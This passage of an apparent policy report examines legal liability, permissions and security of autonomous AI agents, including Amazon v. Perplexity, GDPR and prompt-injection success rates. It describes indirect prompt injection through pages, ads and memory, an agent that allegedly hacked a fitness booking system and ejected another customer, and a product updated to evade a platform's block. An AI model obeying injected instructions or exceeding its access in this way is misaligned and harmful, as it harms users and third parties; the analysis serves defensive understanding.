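This criticism is strongest when different companies develop the model and sell the agent. OpenAI does both for Dots, so it has far less excuse for not knowing how the model and the agent work together. The July amendments also make the AI Office, rather than national authorities, the lead supervisor of systems whose provider made the underlying model.

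### The UK regulators' position

Four British regulators say that autonomy does not reduce a firm's duties. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the ICO enforces data protection law and Ofcom regulates communications. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, an earlier paper from the forum also emphasised that an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law stays the same however autonomous its agents are.

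The CMA had already applied this principle to consumer law in March. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop is responsible. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before use, have people check their decisions and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that businesses must follow the underlying law even though the guidance is not binding.

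The regulators have also admitted that agents cause them difficulty. In April, the DRCF said that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). This is compatible with the October statement, because the law can make a firm responsible for its agent even when the firm has trouble controlling it.

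For the same reason, the regulators and Gardhouse and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Both think existing law applies to agents, but the regulators focus on who must answer to the customer, and Gardhouse and colleagues on whether that party could have prevented the harm. The British approach clearly helps customers, who don't need to find out which company's component failed. It should also encourage businesses to question vendors before buying, although a firm of 20 people usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, while a large bank can insist on answers.

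The CMA's guidance covers agents that businesses use with their customers. How UK consumer law applies to agents that customers use to shop for themselves is "uncertain and untested", according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*. Consumer law does not protect a small firm when it pays another business.

On 16 November the regulators sent the Chancellor and other ministers a letter, which DRCF (2026) describes as an update on their joint work and a statement of what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore himself criticises the government, which to his knowledge had published no position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A missed benefit claim may be much harder to put right than a mistaken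 order, for which a shopper can often get a refund.

### When an agent's provider needs a licence

Financial regulation can apply to the company that supplies an agent as well as to the firm that uses it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A business that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, the FCA's permission to carry on a regulated activity. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the question of authorisation arises when an agent stops giving information and starts to act, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop.

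*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. The vendor of the small firm's agent may need authorisation in the UK if its software logs in to the firm's bank and submits payments, because that looks a lot like a payment initiation service, which UK law already regulates. If the software only fills in the payment form and an employee submits it, the vendor has a better argument that it merely supplies a tool. Agents that ask for approval only above a certain amount, or only for new payees, fall between these two cases. The FCA acknowledges that the boundary can be complex, particularly where a model draws on personal context.

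Authorisation would matter to the firm because it brings supervision and gives many small businesses access to the Financial Ombudsman, which can order an authorised company to pay compensation. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, but it may face much stricter rules under financial law, which focuses on the movement of money.

Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for systems they buy from others, and their senior managers answer for the systems in their areas. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and what liabilities this could create. These responsibilities may change, since the FCA plans a framework for agentic finance that includes agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

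### Orders and promises that an agent makes

American lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models could use a browser. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

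So if the small firm's agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper where the owner wanted 100, the firm has probably bought 1,000 boxes. UETA's rule for correcting mistakes doesn't help the firm, because it protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent.

The firm might object that it never authorised such a large order. If a human agent had placed it, a court would consider actual authority, which the principal gives, and apparent authority, which outsiders reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. These concepts don't fit software neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, says computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot legally be agents. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the same issue in the UK.

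Courts may still borrow ideas from agency law. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that the outcome for a consumer will probably depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether the setup gave others reason to rely on the agent, and what confirmations its workflow included. The firm also doubts whether a consumer has given informed consent to terms only the agent has seen. Calling the agent an instrument could be worse for its user than calling it an employee, because an employer can sometimes argue that an employee was acting outside the job.

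Most of the decided cases concern simpler software, but they point towards holding the business responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The chatbot only supplied text, so the case offers little guidance on unauthorised transactions.

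In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold Ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that doing so breached its contract. A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. A computer has no knowledge in the relevant sense, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This method worked because the program followed fixed rules. When a language model chooses the price, nobody has written a rule for that choice, so it is much less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

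### Recovering the €40,000

The firm still owes the right supplier, because paying a different company does not settle the debt. This is true whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Contract law therefore puts the initial loss on the firm.

The firm's best hope is to recover the money from the company that received it. In most legal systems, a recipient has to return a payment that nobody owed it, whether a person or software sent it. In the largest recent example, which involved human error, Citibank meant to send a small interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020 and sent almost $900 million. Some of the lenders kept about $500 million, and a trial judge allowed it because Revlon did owe them the principal. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2022, partly because the debt was not yet due. The small firm has a simpler claim if it owed the second supplier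 nothing. It could still lose money if that supplier has gone bankrupt, or has spent the payment in good faith before learning of the mistake.

The firm's bank is unlikely to cover the loss. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank that sends money to the account number on the order has executed the order correctly, although it must make reasonable efforts to help recover the funds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. This check would not help if the agent chose the wrong supplier and used that supplier's correct account number. If the name and number don't match, the agent may be the only one that sees the warning.

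Banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments, so the firm could argue that it never authorised this one. The bank would probably reply that the owner authorised all the agent's payments, including the bad ones, by giving it access to the account to pay bills. Payment law developed around customers who approve a transaction themselves, and courts have not yet settled how it applies when a customer gives an AI agent standing permission to pay.

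The firm could next seek compensation from the vendor, but its claim would depend on their contract. Business software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Under that limit, if the subscription costs €300 a month, the firm could recover at most €3,600. It would also have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and vendors rarely promise that an agent will make no mistakes. Some countries restrict unfair terms between businesses, but the firm would need to find a lawyer willing to take on a fairly small case.

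The firm probably has no contract with the model developer unless they are the same company. Without one, it would have to sue in negligence, and courts in England and most American states generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. The employee may have been careless too, but employers seldom recover such losses from their staff, and employment law in many countries restricts such claims.

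So the firm will probably bear most of the loss unless the second supplier returns the money. That result is defensible, because the firm chose to let software pay €40,000 without human review and could have set a lower limit. It is less defensible if the vendor advertised the agent as safe to run unsupervised.

### When the agent harms somebody else

An agent can harm people who never agreed to its use. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The harm in this case was minor, but an agent with access to a hospital's booking system could do the same to a patient.

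A negligence claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the claimant's harm. Both are hard to prove with agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what an autonomous system will do, and courts do not usually require people to guard against harm they could not foresee. Yet a developer can foresee the general type of accident without predicting the exact steps. For example, anyone who sells an agent that makes payments knows that it will sometimes pay the wrong person.

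Srinivasan explains that the California law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability, causation and how to divide the blame.

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness. The revised EU Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by treating software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, the manufacturer must pay even if it took reasonable care. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The law firm Steptoe lists the directive among the EU rules that may apply when an agent's autonomous actions cause damage.

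The directive would not help the small firm recover its €40,000, because only natural persons can claim and purely financial loss does not count. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. If the firm's agent deleted a customer's family photographs while tidying a shared folder, the customer might have a claim against the vendor. The customer would have to show a defect, meaning that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Nobody yet knows how safe people are entitled to expect an agent to be, so a single bad deletion might show a defect or only an error rate that users should have expected.

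### How far liability reaches up the chain

The liability of model developers is the least settled. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds major gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and a model built into an agent probably counts as a component. The claimant would still have to show that the model itself was defective. The developer could reply that it works safely in thousands of other products and that the fault lay in the vendor's scaffolding.

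American courts have begun to consider similar arguments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against a chatbot company and against Google, which the family accused of supplying a component. The companies agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeal court tested the theory. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants. The reasoning was that Workday itself could be the employers' legal "agent", because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. On that reasoning, the vendor of the small firm's agent could face claims over the shortlist. The reasoning would apply less easily to a model developer that has no dealings with employers.

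An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent or AI system is generally in the best position to reduce its risks, since it controls the training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. This is convincing when one company makes the whole product, but less so when a vendor connects tools that the model developer never learns about. The think tank interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous. But regulators approve a self-driving car as a finished product before it reaches the road, whereas a small firm can add a new tool to its agent at any time.

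The threat of lawsuits may also discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, because what they find could become evidence against them. He concludes that governments or credible independent experts must also check developers' work before harm occurs. He is writing about the dangers of the most advanced models. For a misdirected invoice, cost is likely to be the bigger obstacle, since a firm that wanted to prove a defect in the model would have to pay experts to explain why the model chose one supplier's name over another, and their fees could easily exceed €40,000.

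## Permission: whose systems and data an agent may use

When the firm's agent paid the wrong supplier, it used the firm's own bank account. Agents also work inside systems that belong to other people, where a firm can be in the wrong even if its agent follows its instructions exactly.

Suppose the owner tells the agent to order printer toner from a supplier's website, where the firm has an account. "The agent has access to the site" could then mean any of the following:

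- The agent is technically able to use it. The browser has saved the firm's password, so the agent can order toner, but it can also change the delivery address or close the account.
- The user has authorised the agent to use it. The owner wants toner and nothing else.
- The website's owner allows the agent to use it. The supplier might welcome the firm's employees but forbid automated access.

People often confuse the user's permission with the website operator's. When an agent asks its user for permission to open a website, the user cannot consent on the operator's behalf. A working password doesn't prove the operator's consent either, since the website accepts it from anyone who types it.

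The AI Act barely covers what a website's owner allows an agent to do. Its transparency duty protects people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website. The supplier has to rely on older law.

### Computer-misuse law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. A company that sues under its most relevant provision must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Violating the same provision is also a crime, so courts resolve ambiguities in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases.

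Breaking a website's terms of service is not normally enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Court's worry about criminalising "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

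A platform can go further by telling a particular company to stay out. Power Ventures gathered people's social media contacts in one place, accessing Facebook with its customers' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed Facebook to revoke that access even though users had shared their passwords voluntarily. Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing after it received a letter telling it to stop.

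A user's consent did not protect Power Ventures in that case, and it seems unlikely to protect an AI company whose agent logs in to a customer's account after the platform has objected.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI startup, released the web browser Comet in 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on the user's behalf. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page.

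Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its AI products could not use the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon sued in November.

Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Without such a string, the Assistant's visits look much like those of a person using an ordinary browser.

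Perplexity argued that the user's consent is enough. According to the trade publication CX Dive, it complained that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", meaning an assistant who acts for you. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. It argued that software has no intent apart from the user's, and that its own servers never connected to Amazon's. Perplexity had also said publicly that login details stay on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

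Amazon replied that customers cannot give permission on its behalf. The accounts are on its computers, and it had explicitly refused access, as Facebook had done with Power Ventures. It rejected the Safari comparison because the Assistant chooses its own steps, under the direction of Perplexity's servers. In its letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) also objected on security grounds that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

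Both sides have a plausible case. A person who sends an assistant to a shop does not need the shopkeeper's consent first, but the shopkeeper can usually turn the assistant away, and few people would defend an assistant who came back in disguise. Amazon, however, launched its own agents in 2025 and has a commercial reason to keep out everyone else's. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, treats the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

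On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued, though she had called it a close decision. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeal court put her order on hold a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. It set the order aside on 4 August.

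The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and Smith wrote that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced. On the evidence so far, the court thought that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its evidence on security.

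EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) is more cautious, saying the ruling may offer AI developers some protection.

The caution seems right, because the court ruled only on access. It did not reach the question of authorisation, including whether a user's consent overrides a platform's refusal. The *Power Ventures* decision therefore still stands, and an AI company that does enter a platform's computers cannot count on its users' consent to authorise that access.

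Where the browser runs might matter a great deal. Comet runs on the user's machine, whereas each of OpenAI's Dots has its own computer in the cloud. When a Dot opens a shopping site, a machine that OpenAI provides makes the connection, so OpenAI can't argue that only the user's computer contacted the site. It could still argue that the user controls that machine, much as a customer controls a rented server. But it would be strange if an agent's lawfulness depended on whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre, when this makes no difference to the website.

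Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the decision, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That may matter if Amazon can prove it, because Smith limited the ruling to the facts in the record and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering.

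### From hacking law to contract

Smith noted in the August opinion that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon then did so with Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin reports that, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began showing Muse's users a message on 20 September that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

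The usual way to keep software off a website is a file called robots.txt, which lists the programs that should stay away from some or all pages. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave Amazon no user-agent name to put in the file. Even if it had, robots.txt is only a request, which visiting software can ignore.

Contract law helps platforms in one respect, because a customer can break a contract without intending to. But Meta's users have agreed to Amazon's conditions, and Amazon's message reminded them of this, so they, rather than Meta, are most clearly in breach. They are also Amazon's customers, and suing them would be bad for business. Amazon could try to show that Meta induced the breach or had itself accepted the conditions, but either claim would be harder to prove than a customer's breach.

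### When nobody intended to break in

Computer-misuse offences were a good fit for hackers because hackers act knowingly. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access without right that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor.

An agent can break into a system without anyone intending it to. In the Australian fitness-class case, the user may have expected his agent to join a waiting list, not to hack the booking system, as it allegedly did, and the developer probably never knew about the class. The agent cannot be the offender under American law, according to ZwillGen's reading of the Ninth Circuit's decision, because software is not a person capable of intentional access. Perplexity's argument that the user supplies the intent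 works well for a purchase the user requested, but not for a break-in the user would have refused.

The user could still form intent later. If the gym wrote to him and he left the agent running, a prosecutor could argue that he intended the agent's next entry. A developer that saw its agent bypass logins during testing and released it anyway would be a harder case, because that looks like recklessness, which is generally not enough under a law that requires intentional access.

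California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not close this gap, because a claimant must still prove intent wherever the law requires it. The gym would do better to sue for negligence, though it would face the usual difficulties over foreseeability.

Legislators could create an offence of recklessly releasing an agent that breaks into computers. It would cover careless developers, but if loosely worded it might also cover security researchers and small firms that misjudged a setting. A civil duty to take reasonable care seems better for most accidents. Existing offences would still be useful against people who choose an agent because it will break into computers.

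### A supplier that forbids automated access

The small firm is more likely to meet this problem in a supplier's terms of service than in a criminal court. Suppose the toner supplier's terms forbid "bots, scripts or other automated means". An employee accepted them when opening the account six years ago, and nobody has read them since. If the agent logs in with the firm's password and orders toner, the firm may be breaking those terms without knowing it.

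This is unlikely to be a crime. In the US, the firm has a valid account and, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the firm is the one that enters. Under the EU directive, an agent that uses the right password has not breached a security measure. The firm is more exposed under the UK statute, where liability depends on whether the supplier consented to this kind of access and whether the firm knew it hadn't. An owner who has never read the clause probably lacks that knowledge, and prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a case over toner.

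But the firm has probably broken its contract. The supplier could suspend the account or claim its losses, though it would struggle to show much loss from an order it wanted. Damages can be larger when the software takes something valuable. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA, but it then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and in 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment.

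The clause may also hurt the firm when something else goes wrong. If the agent orders far too much toner and the firm asks to return some as a favour, the supplier can point out that the agent should not have been using its system.

The firm's position gets worse once the supplier sends a letter telling it to stop, because the firm can no longer claim it did not know the supplier objected. The supplier might also add a puzzle that visitors must solve to prove they are human. An agent that solves it has arguably breached a security measure, perhaps while the employee who gave the instruction was not watching. Opening a new account after the supplier has closed the old one would be worse still.

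The supplier's clause meets the first three of the four tests. It applies to the agent, forbids what the agent does and deals directly with the risk of unwanted action. It does poorly on the fourth because the supplier can hardly check compliance when the agent's clicks come from the same browser and account as the employee's. A firm that wants to comply can ask the supplier for consent or block the site in the agent's settings. The AI Act does not require the agent's vendor to help, for example by keeping a list of websites that refuse agents.

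### What an agent may read and combine

Permission to enter a system does not determine what the agent may do with the information inside. If the information concerns identifiable people, the GDPR applies to the firm. It exempts consumers who use an agent for purely personal purposes, but still applies to the company that processes the data for them.

Of the principles in Article 5, purpose limitation is the hardest to apply to agents. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Article 5 also limits the data to what the purpose requires.

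Older office software happened to make the GDPR's purpose limitation rule easier to follow, because sick notes and sales figures sat in separate systems and combining them took effort. An agent with access to the whole inbox can combine them in seconds. Suppose the owner asks which of two employees should lead a new project, and the agent finds an email in which one of them explains a series of hospital appointments. She sent it to arrange time off, and using it to judge her suitability is almost certainly incompatible with that purpose. Health data also has extra protection under Article 9.

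Gardhouse and colleagues identify this movement of data from one context into another as a particular privacy problem with agents. The GDPR applies clearly enough in the example, since its scope and duties cover the agent and its principle fits the risk. But the firm can't easily tell whether it is complying. The owner never asked for medical information and might not learn that the agent had used it, because the agent's reply may simply recommend the other employee.

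Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

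Rejecting a job applicant is a standard example of such a decision. If the firm's agent sends rejections by itself, Article 22 plainly applies. It may also apply if the agent draws up a shortlist, even though the owner makes the final choice. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on the score. By the same logic, if the owner never looks beyond the agent's top five applicants, the agent has probably made the decision to reject the others.

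Article 22 of the GDPR barely covers the steps before a decision. An agent can read hundreds of private messages, copy them into its working memory and send some to an outside tool without deciding anything about anyone. The firm's other GDPR duties, including the duty to keep data secure, cover those steps and depend on what the firm lets the agent access.

### Identity, delegated authority and least privilege

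Engineers have their own terms for these problems. Identity means knowing which agent is making a request, and authentication means checking that it is the agent it claims to be. Delegated authority is the power a user passes to the agent. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires.

An agent that borrows its user's password does poorly on all of these. It appears to the website as the user and can do whatever the user can. Many programming interfaces use a better method, a standard called OAuth. The user signs in to the service directly and approves a list of permissions, such as reading a calendar. The service then issues the agent a token, a digital pass that covers only those permissions. The service can identify which application holds the token and can cancel it without changing the user's password. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, for example,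 requires separate consent for sending email.

Tokens bring what the agent can do closer to what the user has authorised, but the match is still rough. It is easy to write a permission such as "may send email", but hard to write one such as "may pay invoices from suppliers we have used before, if the amount looks normal". Least privilege is also hard to apply when nobody knows in advance what a task will involve. To deal with last week's bills, the agent might need the inbox, the accounting software, two suppliers' websites and an old contract in a shared folder. If it has to ask for access to each, the user will soon approve everything without reading. If it has access to them all from the start, a mistake or a successful prompt injection can do more damage.

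NIST took up these problems in a February 2026 concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems with companies. The paper proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and NIST asked the public how to approach it. Its questions included what information an agent's identity should contain, how to issue and revoke its credentials, how to show that it acts on a particular person's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when its actions are hard to predict. The proposal focused on agents inside organisations and drew mainly on existing standards such as OAuth.

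NIST's staff have continued the work in a series of blog posts. The first post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), was published in August and argues for giving agentic AI a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities. Neither the tenets nor the concept paper is binding. Their influence will depend on whether software companies build products around them and whether buyers, insurers and courts come to treat them as ordinary good practice.

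If companies did adopt common methods for identity and delegation, several of the legal questions above would become easier to answer.

| Technical measure | Legal question it would help with | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that websites can check | Did the site know that an agent was visiting, and whose? | Whether the site may refuse it |
| Credentials that a site or user can revoke | When did permission end? | Whether the user's consent could outlast the site's refusal |
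| A verifiable record of delegated authority | Did the user authorise this order or payment? | What a vague instruction covers |
| Least privilege | Did the firm limit the personal data within the agent's reach? | Which data the task really required |

The record of delegated authority might be the most valuable of these to the small firm. In a dispute with its bank over the €40,000, the firm could use the record to show that it had authorised payments only up to €5,000, instead of arguing about what the owner meant by giving the agent access to the account. The record could also count against the firm if it showed that the owner had set no limit.

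A standard that made every agent reliably identifiable would let the toner supplier enforce its terms and would remove much of the suspicion around Muse. But it would also make every agent easy to exclude. Perplexity withheld its agent's name from a company that intended to block it. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, argues for a presumption of authorisation, which would shift the balance back towards users.

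EU payment law offers a more developed model. Since 2019, a licensed payment company has had to identify itself to a customer's bank with a digital certificate instead of posing as the customer. If the customer consents, the bank has had to give the company access unless it has objective grounds to refuse, such as suspected fraud. It cannot refuse merely because the company is a competitor. An agent on an ordinary shopping site has no such duty to identify itself and no such right of access. NIST's work could provide the technical means for agents to identify themselves, but only legislators or courts can give them a right of access.

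## Security: agents that follow an attacker's instructions

An agent with a verifiable identity and narrow credentials can still follow an attacker's instructions. If an attacker places text where the model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction, the attacker can use whatever access the agent has. The agent's identity and credentials are still genuine, so checking them would not reveal the attack to a bank or website.

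### Why a model can mistake data for commands

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-written program passes it to the database in a slot marked as data, and the database won't run it even if it looks like a command. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) explains that agents lose this separation because they use natural language for input, program logic and communication. Developers can label each piece of text with its source and train the model to give the user's words priority, but training only makes this more likely and doesn't guarantee it.

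An attacker who can type to the model can inject instructions directly. Agents are more exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic notes that in a browser this can be an advertisement or a script as well as the page itself.

A hijacked agent can act on an attacker's instruction at once, so good defences matter more for agents than for chatbots, but the usual defences work less well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a model without memory or tools takes one input and produces one output, so filters on both cover it. An agent, however, can do harm by combining steps that its user has authorised individually. For example, the small firm lets its agent read contracts and send email, and a filter that checks each step separately may not detect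 a problem when the agent emails a contract to a stranger.

An attacker's instructions can also take effect long after the agent reads them. For example, text that an agent reads in March may enter its long-term memory and affect a payment in April. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark that tests attacks like this, which build up across sessions.

### Success rates in tests

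Developers publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately, and adds attacks by outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the following figures from Anthropic's 2026 cards.

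| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that worked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
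| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not reported | 0% | The Decoder |

A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting. Every attack on this model failed in a constrained coding environment, but about one in six succeeded when it operated a graphical interface, which is how the firm's agent fills in suppliers' forms.

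Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The measured figure after 200 attempts was lower, at 78.6%, which suggests that attacks almost never work in some scenarios but work quickly in others, and an attacker can look for the latter.

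Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in coding tasks than the older Opus 4.6, but its test used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach to find what works, so the model may not have become weaker. US government researchers showed in January 2025 that the rate depends heavily on the attacks used. Known attacks hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, and new attacks written for the test raised this to 81%.

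The success rate of prompt injection attacks is still clearly falling. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to these attacks, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* found further improvement in a later release. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers do not choose at random. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

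Even at a rate of 2%, an attacker could succeed against many firms. If an attacker sent 15 different malicious invoices to each of 10,000 firms, Gray Swan's result for Opus 5 carried over, and the firms had no other controls, about 200 of them would pay. The losses could also come in clusters, because many firms' agents run on the same model and an invoice that fools one agent could fool hundreds. It therefore seems unwise to give an agent access on the assumption that its model will resist every attack.

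### Conforming without limiting access

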